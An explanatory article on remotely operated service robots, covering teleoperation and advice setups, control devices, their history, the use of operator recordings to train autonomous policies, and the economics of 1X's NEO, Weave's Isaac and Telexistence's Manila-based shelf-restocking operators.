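# Remotely operated service robots and the training of autonomous ones

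## What a remotely operated service robot is

A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production, such as tidying a home or stocking a shop. Some service robots now on sale depend on remote operators, who control, correct or advise the machine over a network. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* watched one such robot, the humanoid NEO from the California company 1X, fold a shirt. It took two minutes, and a person in a virtual-reality headset guided the arms, according to the account quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its chores in that test by itself. In a customer's home, the operator would be a 1X employee in another building who sees through the robot's cameras.

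Such a session produces a folded shirt and a recording of a person folding it with the robot's hands. Developers train software on these recordings, hoping it will later fold shirts without an operator. Whether this works, and how soon, will determine whether remote operators are needed temporarily or permanently.

### Three ways to divide the work

Teleoperation is the direct control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance. In full teleoperation, the person controls every movement, so the robot stays still when the person does. Hemdon (1992), in *A Historical Perspective of Remote Operations and Robotics in Nuclear Facilities*, gives the defining condition that the operator is "ALWAYS directly in the control loop".

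Under autonomy with interventions, a learned program controls the robot's movements, and a remote operator intervenes by taking over or correcting the robot when the program stalls or is about to make a mistake. Two measures of the remaining human work are the intervention share, which is the fraction of a robot's working time during which an operator is engaged, and robots per operator, which is the number of robots one operator on duty can serve. Both equal one in full teleoperation. If operators are engaged for a tenth of the working time, one person could in principle serve ten robots, though fewer if several need help at once.

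With remote advice, the machine controls all its own movements. Its software sends a question, a person answers, and the software weighs the answer against its own sensor readings. Self-driving taxis are not service robots in the sense used here, but they provide the best-documented cases. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who respond to requests from the car with suggestions that the driving system "can decide to use or reject". The software may still follow bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an adviser and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can also drive a car directly, at up to 10 miles per hour.

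If the connection breaks, a robot under full teleoperation has to stop where it is, while a robot with a capable program of its own carries on until it needs help. Several of the car companies told Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull off the road if they cannot reach an adviser in time. The arrangements also leave different records. Full teleoperation produces a complete example of the task, an intervention produces a short example of getting out of a particular difficulty, and advice produces a choice but no movement for a robot to copy.

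One product can combine autonomy and remote operation. 1X expects NEO to do most chores by itself, but owners can also schedule sessions in which an operator does the harder ones.

### What travels over the connection

The robot sends the operator video, usually from cameras on its head and wrists, along with the angle of each joint, the opening of the gripper and sometimes the force on it. The operator sends back motion commands. The engineer Raymond Goertz, in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, counted seven motions that a general-purpose command must specify: three that shift an object, three that turn it and one that grips it. A two-armed robot therefore needs at least fourteen numbers, refreshed many times a second, and more to drive its base and turn its head.

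Software has to translate the operator's gestures into the robot's movements. *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) uses an ordinary phone as the controller. At the start, the program stores the pose (position and orientation) of both the phone and the robot's hand. It then measures how far the phone has moved and turned since the start, corrects for the different axes of phone and robot, and applies the same change to the hand's starting pose. Because only the change matters, the operator can stand anywhere, and can scale the motion so that a wide sweep of the arm moves the gripper only a little.

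A further calculation, inverse kinematics, finds joint angles that would put the robot's hand in the commanded pose, and the motors then have to reach those angles. In the wheeled humanoid that Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Pixel*, each joint's motor pushes in proportion to the gap between the joint's actual and commanded angles, with added torque to damp the movement and support the arm's weight. The gripper works similarly. Its response to the gap can be weak, so that it yields around a delicate object, or strong, for a firm hold.

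Communication is delayed in both directions. The operator acts on a picture of the past, and the robot's surroundings may change again before the command arrives. At Motional, a self-driving car company, information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the adviser and 80 to travel back, according to Markey's office. In those 380 milliseconds, which don't include human reaction time, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 19 centimetres, enough to knock over the glass it was reaching for. An operator can compensate only by moving slowly or pausing to see the result of each movement. Delay matters less for advice, because the machine keeps its balance and avoids obstacles without waiting for an answer, but the answer can still be wrong if the scene has changed. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving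 dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for advice.

### Control devices

NEO's operators wear a Quest 3, a consumer headset, and hold a motion controller in each hand, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Headsets are light and portable, and they give the operator a first-person view. Their main weakness, as *UniBiDex* (2026) explains, is that human and robot arms bend differently, so a gesture that is easy for a person may require joint angles the robot cannot reach. This slows the work and causes failures. Headset operators also work mostly by sight, since a consumer headset and its controllers convey little about whether a surface is soft or hard.

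A view that lags behind the wearer's head contributes to motion sickness. The small humanoid in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a neck that trails the operator's head by about 100 milliseconds, and the software masks the lag by rotating the displayed picture the opposite way. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a system that sends no video to the headset. The headset steers the robot's head while the operator watches an ordinary monitor, which saves the time needed to encode, transmit and render video for the headset.

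A leader arm is a mechanical counterpart of the robot's own arm. The operator moves it by hand, and the robot's arm, the follower, copies its joint angles. This removes the need for inverse kinematics and largely prevents impossible commands, because the leader's design keeps it out of postures the follower cannot reach. Some versions also push back against the operator's hand when the follower meets resistance. Leader arms are bulky, and a leader built for one robot seldom suits another without redesign. They can also be expensive. *U-ARM* (2025), which proposes a much cheaper design, puts the cost of ALOHA, a well-known two-armed system, at $24,000.

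The most familiar devices are a screen with a mouse, joystick or game controller. In *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator*, Azizi, Sla and colleagues (2026) at TU Delft in the Netherlands put a wheeled base and a robot arm under one game controller, with a button that switches the joysticks between driving and reaching. Four untrained people used it to carry a bottle from one surface to another. The drawback of such a simple setup is that the operator does one thing at a time. An adviser needs even less equipment, only a screen that shows the situation and a way to send the answer.

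The choice of device has a large effect on speed. In Hemdon's comparison of nuclear equipment, a powered arm under switch control took about 500 times as long as a person working by hand. Joystick control cut that to between 40 and 80 times, and a mechanical leader and follower cut it to eight. Rayyan and colleagues tested their phone system with seven newcomers, who controlled a robot with a multi-fingered hand. They averaged 74 seconds for six pick-and-place movements, compared with 23 seconds for a person working by hand, and about 19 seconds to open an egg container and empty it, compared with 7. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with the nuclear figures. The phone system's results also somewhat understate the slowdown, because the person working by hand moved at the deliberate pace of someone giving a demonstration.

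### From radioactive material to training data

The leader arm is the oldest of these devices that closely resembles its modern form. Goertz worked at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where staff had to handle radioactive material without touching it. The laboratory's mechanical arm of 1949 was experimental. A 1954 version, which could lift 25 pounds, went into commercial production and was still widely used when Hemdon wrote in 1992. The operator stood behind a protective window and moved one arm, and a mechanical linkage reproduced the motion in a second arm on the other side of the barrier. Hemdon explained that this work needed flexible equipment because repairs in nuclear plants were typically not repetitive, structured or planned, and this reasoning applies to housework too.

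In 1974, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell proposed "supervisory control", in which a person directs machines that carry out part of the work themselves. Susumu Tachi, a Japanese roboticist, combined this idea with a more immersive kind of teleoperation. In *Forty Years of Telexistence*, Tachi (2019) recalls realising, while walking down a laboratory corridor on 19 September 1980, that operators would feel present at a robot's location if the robot gave their eyes the images they would have received there. Tachi called this "telexistence". In the United States, Marvin Minsky independently proposed the similar idea of "telepresence".

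An eight-year Japanese research project took up the concept in 1983. In Tachi's design, several mobile robots worked by themselves in hazardous places and reported their progress to a supervisory controller, while one person issued broad spoken commands. When a robot met a task beyond its abilities, the operator would take control of it through telexistence. Companies offered this combination of autonomy and human intervention to households four decades later. Tachi later extended the idea to ordinary jobs, proposing that factory staff could work from other countries, where time differences would make night shifts unnecessary. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, Telexistence, a Tokyo company that Tachi chaired, built a prototype in 2018 that fed sea turtles on the Ogasawara Islands while its operator sat 1,000 kilometres away in central Tokyo.

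In these projects remote control was a way to get a job done at a distance or to make an operator feel present there. Since the late 2010s researchers have increasingly wanted the operator's movements themselves, as examples for training robots. RoboTurk, a system from 2018, let a scattered crowd supply such examples by steering robots with their phones. According to Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, early robot datasets often came from scripted programs that repeated a few behaviours, such as grasping, and later ones used human operators to cover more tasks and settings. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, attributes the demand for such recordings to the lack of a public stock of robot data comparable to the enormous stock of text available to developers of language models. Ye and colleagues converted selections from six families of robot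 datasets, some physical and some simulated, into a single format. The result holds 972,324 episodes and about 10,200 hours, or roughly 38 seconds an episode.

A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements, and a demonstration is a recording of a task done under human control. The headset or leader arm normally only steers the robot. The recording comes from the robot itself and consists of camera images, joint angles, the actions taken under the operator's control and the time of each. Sensors run at different rates, so Azizi and colleagues align the streams to the camera's timing. They also discard frames that are too dark or blurred. Each training example then pairs the sensor readings at one instant with the action that followed. At 30 images a second, a two-minute demonstration would give about 3,600 such pairs. In Potter's description,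 the policy receives the images and joint angles and predicts the next action, and the training program compares this prediction with the recorded action and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. The direct copying described here is its simplest form, called behavioural cloning. If the policy is a large neural network that also takes a spoken or written instruction, engineers call it a vision-language-action model.

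Developers and researchers disagree about the long-term role of remote operation. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, regards it as a stage on the way to autonomy, with data from customers' homes improving the policy until the robot does most of the work by itself. Tachi envisions it as a lasting way for people in one place to sell physical labour in another. Other developers expect robots to learn with few remote operators. One of them, the home-robot company Sunday, collects its examples from people who wear sensor gloves while doing chores in their own homes.

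## The view that remote operation is a stage on the way to autonomy

Companies that follow Børnich's plan sell robots before the software can do the work, and expect the sales to help finish the software. As recordings from customers' homes improve the policy, robots need less help from operators, so the service gets cheaper and attracts more customers, whose homes yield more recordings. The industry calls this loop the data flywheel.

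The argument rests on four claims. A robot with remote operators is useful from the first day. Paying customers therefore fund the collection of data in real homes. Those data reduce the help robots need. Cheaper service then brings more robots and more data. All four claims have to be true for remote operation to be a passing stage, and each depends on different facts.

### What each claim needs

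An operator can work in an unfamiliar kitchen without any training data, because a person can recognise the dishwasher, guess where the glasses go and notice the cat. A company can therefore sell help with chores that its software has never attempted. But an operator cannot make up for weak hardware, so the robot's hands must be good enough for a person to finish a chore through them at a speed and quality worth paying for.

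Steve Crowe, an editor at the trade publication The Robot Report, thought the industry was far from building robots that could do whole chores. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, pointed out that laundry includes emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting clothes away, and that no company had shown a robot doing all of it. A robot that only folds leaves the owner to do the other steps. This matters more than slowness, because the owner can be out while a slow robot works.

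The claim about funding rests on how much homes differ. Putting a cup in a cupboard is a different task in each house because the cups, doors and shelves differ, and children and pets get in the way. 华尔街见闻's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026), a Chinese business report, uses this example to explain why 1X chose the least standardised setting available. Contrary Research's *1X*, an investor research report, explains that many competitors begin in industry, but 1X considers homes the best place to train a general-purpose robot.

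To get this variety without customers, a company would have to rent and furnish many rooms, then think of chores to do in them. Customers supply the rooms, the mess and the chores, and they pay for the robot. They also tend to ask for help with tasks the robot cannot do, so operators spend their time recording the examples the policy lacks. This works only if enough people buy robots that still need help and let the company keep the recordings. The recordings must also be good enough to learn from, although the operator's first duty is to finish the customer's chores.

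The third claim, that data reduce the need for help, is the most demanding, because what a robot learns in some homes has to work in others. Suppose it did not, and each robot needed constant help for its first six months in a new home, half as much for the next six, and so on. If the company doubled its fleet every six months, half of its robots would always be new. The average intervention share would stay at about two thirds while the growth continued, even though every customer saw steady improvement. The loop works only if a robot entering the company's ten-thousandth home needs less help at the start than the first robot did in the first home.

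Greater autonomy also reduces the supply of demonstrations. A robot that works two hours a day under full teleoperation yields two hours of demonstrations. Once operators control it for only a tenth of that time, it yields twelve minutes. The company then needs ten times as many robots to collect demonstrations at the old rate, unless it can also train on work that the robots did successfully by themselves.

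Growth in turn requires that robots quickly come to need less human help. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day under full teleoperation, the company would have to fill 2,500 eight-hour shifts every day. With 100,000 robots it would have to fill 25,000, unless operators were by then needed for only a tenth of the working time. Lower costs must also lead to lower prices or better service, and customers must want the result. Placing robots does not by itself create demand. According to 华尔街见闻, the Japanese investment group SoftBank built about 27,000 units of Pepper, a humanoid that greeted people in shops, banks and hotels, and stopped production in 2020 because steady commercial demand had never developed.

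### NEO: a general robot with heavy remote control

1X started in Norway in 2014 as Halodi Robotics. Its earlier robot, EVE, had two arms on a wheeled base and began working in factories and some commercial buildings in 2022. The company began focusing on homes in 2023 and developed NEO, a 30-kilogram robot that walks on two legs.

Pre-orders for the NEO home robot opened on 28 October 2025. Buyers could pay $20,000 for "Early Access", with priority delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month and receive the robot at a later, unspecified date (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Deliveries would begin mainly in the United States and extend to other countries from 2027.

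The announcement divided NEO's abilities into things it would do from the first day and things it would learn. It would open the door to guests, fetch items, turn off the lights at night, fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy rooms. Owners could give it a list of chores and a time to do them. During the bookable operator sessions, which 1X calls Expert Mode, NEO would learn while the work got done. 1X tells early customers on its product page to expect only basic autonomy, according to 华尔街见闻. Sacra's investor research, *1X Technologies*, goes further and describes near-term operation as largely the work of vetted remote operators.

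*The Wall Street Journal*'s test supports that description, since NEO reportedly did no chore by itself and the intervention share was therefore one. At two minutes a shirt, a load of thirty would occupy an operator for an hour. The software still had far to go, and a customer who had taken that robot home would have been buying remote labour and a promise of autonomy. The test cannot show what customers will receive, because it was a single session with a robot that 1X did not plan to deliver until the following year. It also does not refute the company's plan, which assumes a great deal of help at the beginning.

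Many people reserved one anyway. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that the company booked its whole first year of production, 10,000 robots, in five days. But a reservation required only a $200 deposit, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit* (2025), so 10,000 deposits come to $2 million. If every customer bought at the full price, 1X would receive $200 million, though those who choose to subscribe will pay less at first.

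A subscription leaves much of the risk with the company. The minimum term is six months, according to Sacra, so a customer could return a $20,000 robot after paying $2,994. Matching the purchase price would take about 40 months of payments. Customers may eventually pay for data collection, but so far investors have. Raising money from them has also been harder than the orders would lead one to expect. In 2025, at a valuation of $10 billion, 1X sought $1 billion and raised less than half that amount, according to people cited in 凤凰网's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026).

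1X built a factory in Hayward, California, to fill the orders. It took three months to set up, covers 58,000 square feet and employs more than 200 people, who make motors, batteries, hands and other parts. On 30 April 2026 the company announced that full-scale production had begun. It said that Hayward and a second plant in San Carlos, due to open later that year, could together make up to 10,000 robots a year, and that it planned to exceed 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. Output at that point was probably small. The Hayward staff had made 17,000 motors, and 凤凰网 lists 75 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, for NEO. If each has its own motor, 17,000 would equip fewer than 230 robots.

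In the same announcement, Børnich answered the question that customers asked most often, "Where is my NEO?" He said some would get their robots in 2026 and others later. The first robots off the line were going to 1X's own staff, who would test them at home. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* likewise reported that the factory's output in the spring was reserved for internal use and research, and that the first private deliveries were planned by the end of the year. By 27 August no NEO had reached a consumer, according to 凤凰网. On 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise of deliveries in 2026. Employees were using a defective NEO head, without its body, to control televisions and other devices at home. It is unclear whether any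 customer has received a complete robot since then.

As far as is known, 1X has not yet used data from paying customers to improve NEO's software and sent the improved version back to them. In the meantime, the company is collecting data from employees' homes and from its own factory, where robots carry parts to assembly workers. Testing in employees' homes exposes the robot to real household conditions and lets 1X find dangerous faults before a stranger does. But employees know how the robot works and have reason to be patient with it, and 1X bears the cost.

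A delay in placing robots in homes has one advantage for the training data. NEO went on sale with hands that had 22 degrees of freedom, and in July 2026 1X presented a hand with 25 and touch sensors across its fingertips. Recordings from the old hand contain no commands for the extra movements or readings from the new sensors, so they are less useful for training the new hand. If 1X had already placed thousands of robots in homes, it would have had to replace their hands or train for two designs.

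Where the first robots go also affects what recordings they provide. EQT, a private equity firm that has invested in 1X, plans to place 10,000 NEOs in the companies it owns, which would take a meaningful share of the Hayward factory's first-year output, according to humanoid.guide's *1X opens California factory, aims for 10,000 Neo humanoid units*. Those robots would bring in revenue and recordings, but the recordings would come from workplaces. The argument for starting with homes is that they are more varied than workplaces.

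### Isaac 0 and Isaac 1: beginning with one chore

Weave Robotics instead started with a robot that does most of its work by itself. Isaac 0, its first home robot, stands in one place and folds laundry, and a remote operator makes a short correction when it goes wrong. It costs $7,999 or $450 a month. The owner brings the clothes to the robot, so it does not need to walk, open doors or find anything.

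In July 2026 Weave opened pre-orders for a mobile successor, Isaac 1, at $7,999 or $449 a month. According to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026), customers can expect it to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. Popa (2026), in *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, describes a wheeled machine without fingers and presents the design as a bet that a home robot needs neither fingers nor legs. The robot cannot climb stairs and will struggle with many household objects, but it has fewer parts to control and pay for, and fewer that can break.

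Isaac 1 costs $12,001 less than NEO to buy but only $50 a month less to rent. A Weave subscriber's payments add up to the robot's purchase price in about 18 months, less than half the time it takes with NEO. Weave therefore has less money tied up in each robot while it waits for the software to improve.

Expert Mode can give 1X complete examples of unfamiliar chores, while Weave mostly gets short corrections. But Weave's corrections all concern the same task, which makes it easier to see whether the software is improving. 1X has to spread its recordings over many chores, so it might collect a lot of data without having enough on any one of them.

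A robot that begins with one chore can be mostly autonomous when it goes on sale, so the company needs few operators and the customer's experience does not depend on their being available. Weave will later report whether its corrections have become rarer, and those figures will be a better guide than NEO's plans to how quickly robots come to need less human help. But skill at folding shirts on a fixed surface may not help much with making a bed. Isaac 1 has to move between rooms, recognise what is out of place and handle large sheets, and Isaac 0 does none of these. If the new robot needs much more help than its predecessor, Weave will face the problem that 1X started with, though with a product already on sale and a cheaper machine.

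For remote operation to lead to autonomy, 1X's robots must come to need less human help across a wide range of chores before the company can no longer afford the operators. Weave needs each new chore to take less effort to add than the one before. Otherwise its robot will amount to a series of separate appliances in one body.

### If the need for help does not fall

A company can get stuck between these stages. The customer pays a fixed price, but each hour of help costs the company money. Selling more robots then increases the losses, while withdrawing the operators would remove the usefulness that persuaded people to buy. A one-time sale may be worse than a subscription, because the company spends the $20,000 early and still owes the customer help years later. The company would in effect be running a cleaning service with expensive equipment and slow staff. 华尔街见闻 concludes that NEO's success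 depends on how fast interventions become rarer, since remote staff raise costs and customers are unlikely to tolerate their presence for long.

Investors are already pricing in this risk. In August 2026 SoftBank was in talks to buy a majority of 1X at a valuation of about $6 billion, according to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*. 1X had sought $10 billion the year before, but $6 billion is still a very high valuation for a company that had not yet delivered its main product to a consumer. 华尔街见闻 describes the deal as a bet that the robots will need less and less human help.

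The makers reply that remote operators are not the only source of improvement. 1X says that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, and EQT, an investor, repeats the claim in *Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot*. Another source is the world model that 1X (2026) announced in January, which learns mostly from internet video and needs robot data only for fine-tuning. If this works, the company can keep improving NEO even when its customers' homes produce few demonstrations. But a competitor could also learn from the same videos without having sold any robots, which would weaken the flywheel argument.

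1X also argues that people misjudge what is difficult about humanoids. In its account of the factory, the company calls them a manufacturing problem and says that making its own components gives it the lowest hardware costs. Cheaper robots would leave more of each fee to pay operators and let 1X build a larger fleet for the same money. But they would not reduce the operator time each robot needs, so 1X would still lose money on labour if its robots needed constant attention.

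The terms of sale also give 1X some protection against losses. Owners book Expert Mode sessions in advance, so the company can ration them, spread them evenly through the day and refuse chores that take too long. A customer who wants a shelf tidied by evening does not need an operator at any particular minute. But rationing also means NEO does less for its owner while its software is least capable, which weakens the promise that the robot is useful from the first day.

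Crowe suggested that 1X present NEO as a platform for remote work, with operators miles away cleaning homes and hotels or helping in eldercare facilities. The company could then earn subscription income long before autonomy is ready, even if its robots never came to need less human help. Crowe called remote operation "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline", and cited an estimate of $386 billion for the world's home-cleaning market in 2024. Recordings would keep accumulating, so 1X could still automate one chore after another. But a company that can make money this way has no deadline for replacing its operators, and Crowe placed reliable autonomy in "the distant future".

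## The view that remote operation will last as labour sold across distance

Crowe's remote-work platform would have operators clean homes from miles away. The same kind of network can also connect homes to operators in other countries, where wages are much lower. On this view, the wage gap is reason enough to use remote operators, whether or not the robots learn to work by themselves, and remote operation will last as long as the gap does.

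### The argument from wages

Matt Beane, then a doctoral student at MIT's Sloan School of Management, suggested in *The Avatar Economy* (MIT Technology Review, 2012) that low-wage workers abroad could control robots remotely. Many of the jobs that are hardest to automate are also badly paid. A landscaper, for example, deals with varied tasks, uneven ground and specialised tools in a single day, and no robot was intelligent enough to do that for $8 an hour. A remote worker could supply the intelligence the robot lacked. In theory, a thousand times as many people could then compete for the same job, and someone would always be willing to do it for less than a worker in Madrid or Houston. Beane believed this "could begin to occur on a mass scale within a decade".

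In *The Great Convergence* (2016), the economist Richard Baldwin explains globalisation through the costs of moving goods, ideas and people. Steam power made it cheap to ship goods, so factories could sell to distant customers. Digital communication made it cheap to send instructions and know-how, so companies could run factories abroad. Moving people is still expensive, and anyone whose work requires their presence has to travel or migrate. Baldwin expected telepresence and remotely controlled robots to bring this cost down too, so that a cleaner in Manila could clean hotel rooms in Oslo. Baldwin's *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019) calls people who work in one country while living in another "telemigrants" and what they supply "remote intelligence", a counterpart to artificial intelligence.

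Mark Graham, a geographer who studies digital work, revived the argument in 2026. Clients can already hire people almost anywhere to label images or transcribe recordings, and the workers compete across continents. Cleaning and shelf-stacking stayed out of this planetary labour market because the worker had to be on site. Graham expects remotely operated robots to bring such "stubbornly local" work into it.

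Hiring remote workers at lower wages saves money only if they are not too slow. Someone who earns a seventh as much and takes three times as long still costs less than half as much per task. Newcomers using Rayyan and colleagues' phone controller took roughly that long. Hemdon gave a figure of eight times as long for mechanical leader and follower arms, which would eliminate the saving. The robot and the connection also cost money, so the slowdown has to be well below the wage ratio.

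### Drinks restocked from Manila

The best-documented attempt to sell physical work in this way comes from Telexistence, the Tokyo company that Tachi chaired. Its robots stand behind the drinks fridges of Japanese convenience stores and move bottles and cans from a storage shelf to the display shelves. In 2019, before the service began, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government had already described a scenario in which people living in other countries operated robots that staffed convenience stores.

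The operators were in Tokyo at first. In May 2022 the company advertised for part-time staff to work nine-hour shifts in an office there for 1,450 yen an hour (then $11.41), and up to 1,800 yen at night, according to SoraNews24 (2022). The robot's software handled ordinary restocking, and the operators dealt with whatever it could not. Online commenters wondered why anyone should have to commute to an office to work remotely.

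By the following summer, Telexistence was recruiting for similar work in Makati, Manila's financial district. Its advert, *VR Operator*, offered 15,000 to 16,000 pesos a month for eight-hour shifts, with health insurance and paid training. Recruits would be employed by Astro Robotics, a Philippine company, and would have to work in its office. Their duties included correcting restocking errors in virtual reality, checking that all the robots were running, ordering a restock when drinks ran low and passing faults to the repair team. In December 2023 Astro Robotics had more than thirty employees controlling robots in Japan, and its president described the project as still in its pilot phase, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023).

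Michael Beltran visited the office for the news site Rest of World in October 2025. According to the passage of his report that Human Progress reproduces, around 60 young men and women there monitor robots in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson shops in Tokyo, day and night. When a robot drops a can, one of them may put on a headset and use joysticks to recover it. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which draws on the same report, these failures happen about 4% of the time. Each operator manages up to 50 robots and earns about $250 to $315 a month, roughly what a call-centre agent earns.

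The figures are inconsistent if the 4% is the share of the robots' time that needs intervention. Fifty robots working an eight-hour shift total 400 robot-hours, and 4% of that is 16 hours of help, twice as much as one person could give. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports about 50 takeovers per shift, each lasting up to five minutes. That is at most four hours and ten minutes, or about 1% of the robots' time. An operator may usually have far fewer than 50 robots, which would make 50 a maximum rather than an average. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, so a staff of 60 can keep about 14 on duty, with some 20 robots each.

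The job combines watching with short spells in virtual reality. Rowel Atienza, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that repeatedly putting on the goggles can be exhausting and that suddenly being cut off from one's surroundings can cause accidents. At 50 takeovers a shift, an operator would go in and out of virtual reality about every ten minutes. The job was advertised as better than "another boring BPO job", meaning the outsourced office and call-centre work that many Filipinos do, and as one in which the first recruits might become supervisors or managers.

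### How much of the saving comes from wages

At 22 eight-hour shifts a month, the Manila pay comes to $1.40 to $1.80 an hour. The Tokyo advert offered six to eight times as much for nearly the same job. Holistic News compares the Manila pay with a Japanese minimum wage of almost $2,400 a month, but that figure is probably too high, since even the wage in the Tokyo advert comes to only about $2,000 for the same hours.

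Juan Paolo Villonco, who founded Astro Robotics, explained the business by saying that people willing to stack shelves in Japan are hard to find and very expensive. That compares a remote operator in Manila with a shelf-stacker in Tokyo. Isolating the effect of moving the job abroad requires comparing the Manila operator with a Tokyo operator running the same robots. If each robot needed its own operator, moving the job would save nearly $10 for each hour a robot worked. The saving falls to about 50 cents with 20 robots per operator, and to about 20 cents with 50.

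The savings are still worthwhile, at $140 to $350 a month for a robot that runs day and night. But most of the reduction in labour came from software that lets one person look after many shops, and it would have been possible in Tokyo too. The Manila office also has no advantage for night work, because Manila is only an hour behind Tokyo. Besides the savings, the office makes recruitment easier, which matters because employers in Japan struggle to fill such jobs.

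Wage differences therefore matter most where robots are least capable, so the view is most plausible for homes, where robots still need the most help. 1X would at first gain far more per robot from low wages than Telexistence does, but it would lose most of its reason to hire abroad if its robots became more autonomous.

Few jobs have moved yet. The 60 people in Manila serve more than 300 shops, or about one person for every five shops. FamilyMart alone had around 16,000 shops in 2022, according to NVIDIA, whose chips run the robots. If every FamilyMart shop had a robot and the ratio stayed the same, the work would employ about 3,200 people.

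### The next robots

Telexistence does not plan to keep selling its operators' time as it does now. In 2025 the company agreed to give Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco developer of robot policies, the teleoperation data that its operators in Manila produce. The partners would use the data to train a vision-language-action model to recover from errors, such as drinks that had rolled over inside the display shelves, and so turn the remaining manual work into "fully autonomous operations" (Telexistence, 2025).

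On 19 November 2026 FamilyMart and Telexistence announced a wider rollout, beginning in January 2027, of a newer robot, TX GHOST, and a digital storage shelf that tracks stock. The robot can put out up to about 1,800 drinks a day. It does most of the work by itself, and Telexistence's operators help remotely when, for example, a drink has fallen over. Telexistence (2026) expects this help to shrink as data accumulate, but did not say where the operators would be. The company calls remote operation an entrance to robots that can work by themselves. The firm takes its name from Tachi's idea of permanent work at a distance, but its plan is now close to Børnich's.

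The rollout is also smaller than some early reports suggested. FamilyMart told J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026) that the robots would go to shops that wanted them. In 2022 the chain had announced a plan to put an older model, TX SCARA, in 300 shops, according to AdverTimes' *コンビニ“あるある”「レジに人がいない」問題の改善も狙う ファミマが明かした「飲料補充ロボット」で生まれる“時間の使い道* (2026). FamilyMart found, by its own measurement, that the time spent managing and restocking drinks fell by about 70% in the shops that tried the new system. Staff still have to fill the storage shelf, but they can use the time saved to serve customers waiting at the till.

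Some shop owners may not want a robot. *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) collects online comments, including one from a person who claimed to own two FamilyMart franchises. This person believed that installation cost 1.2 million yen and that most shops made less than 100,000 yen a month in net profit, so the robot would cost at least a year's profit. Another commenter, who claimed to have worked with the robot, complained of frequent faults that each meant using a tablet or calling someone. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but these point to a limit of remote operation. An operator abroad can stand a bottle up again but cannot unpack a delivery or repair the robot, so the shop still needs people on site.

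Automating one task need not end the demand for remote staff, because a company can move its operators to harder tasks. Telexistence and Seven-Eleven Japan are developing a humanoid robot for shops, Astra, which they aim to introduce in 2029. A humanoid that takes on several routine jobs will probably need more help at first than an arm that only moves drinks. Telexistence also launched a service in January 2026 that sells recordings of robot movements to other developers, charging by the hour and by the difficulty of the task. Demand for these recordings does not depend on shops needing their shelves filled.

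Call centres suggest that automation and offshoring can grow together for a while. Fortune reported in 2026 that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had used industry data from 2016 to 2025 to show that call-centre employment in the Philippines had continued to rise, even though the work seems easy for AI to take over. But call centres were a large industry before AI arrived, while remote robot operation is starting small, when the robots already do most of the work, so it has no existing workforce for cheaper service to expand.

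### Beane's decade and after

The mass offshoring of physical work that Beane predicted within a decade had not begun when that decade ended in July 2022. In May 2022, Telexistence was hiring its operators in Tokyo, and its robots were not yet in regular commercial use. The convenience-store chain Lawson was also looking for remote operators that year, but they were to appear as animated characters on self-checkout screens, where they could advise customers but not handle goods. By late 2026, offshoring had reached dozens of robot operators in Manila and some of Waymo's remote advisers, who also work in the Philippines.

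The forecast went wrong partly because robot bodies took longer to develop than fast connections. Beane had thought that a connection good enough for varied work might be harder to provide than a cheap robot body and its controls. According to the article, a "perfect" connection would run at 160 megabits per second, and well-connected users in major American and European cities could expect one by 2014 or 2015. The cheap telepresence robots of 2012, such as the $6,000 VGo, were essentially screens on wheels. In the summer of 2026, 1X was still preparing to deliver its first humanoids to households.

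Beane's article came closer to predicting how operators would work. It imagined one driver supervising 50 mostly autonomous taxis, and 50 was later reported as the maximum number of robots per operator in Manila. But supervising that many machines requires good software, and the wage argument was supposed to hold without it.

### An estimate for whole economies

Even if companies can offshore work in this way, the effect on poorer countries may be small. Baldwin and the economist Jonathan Dingel studied the question in 2021 for work done at a computer, and judged that telemigration was unlikely to transform most emerging economies.

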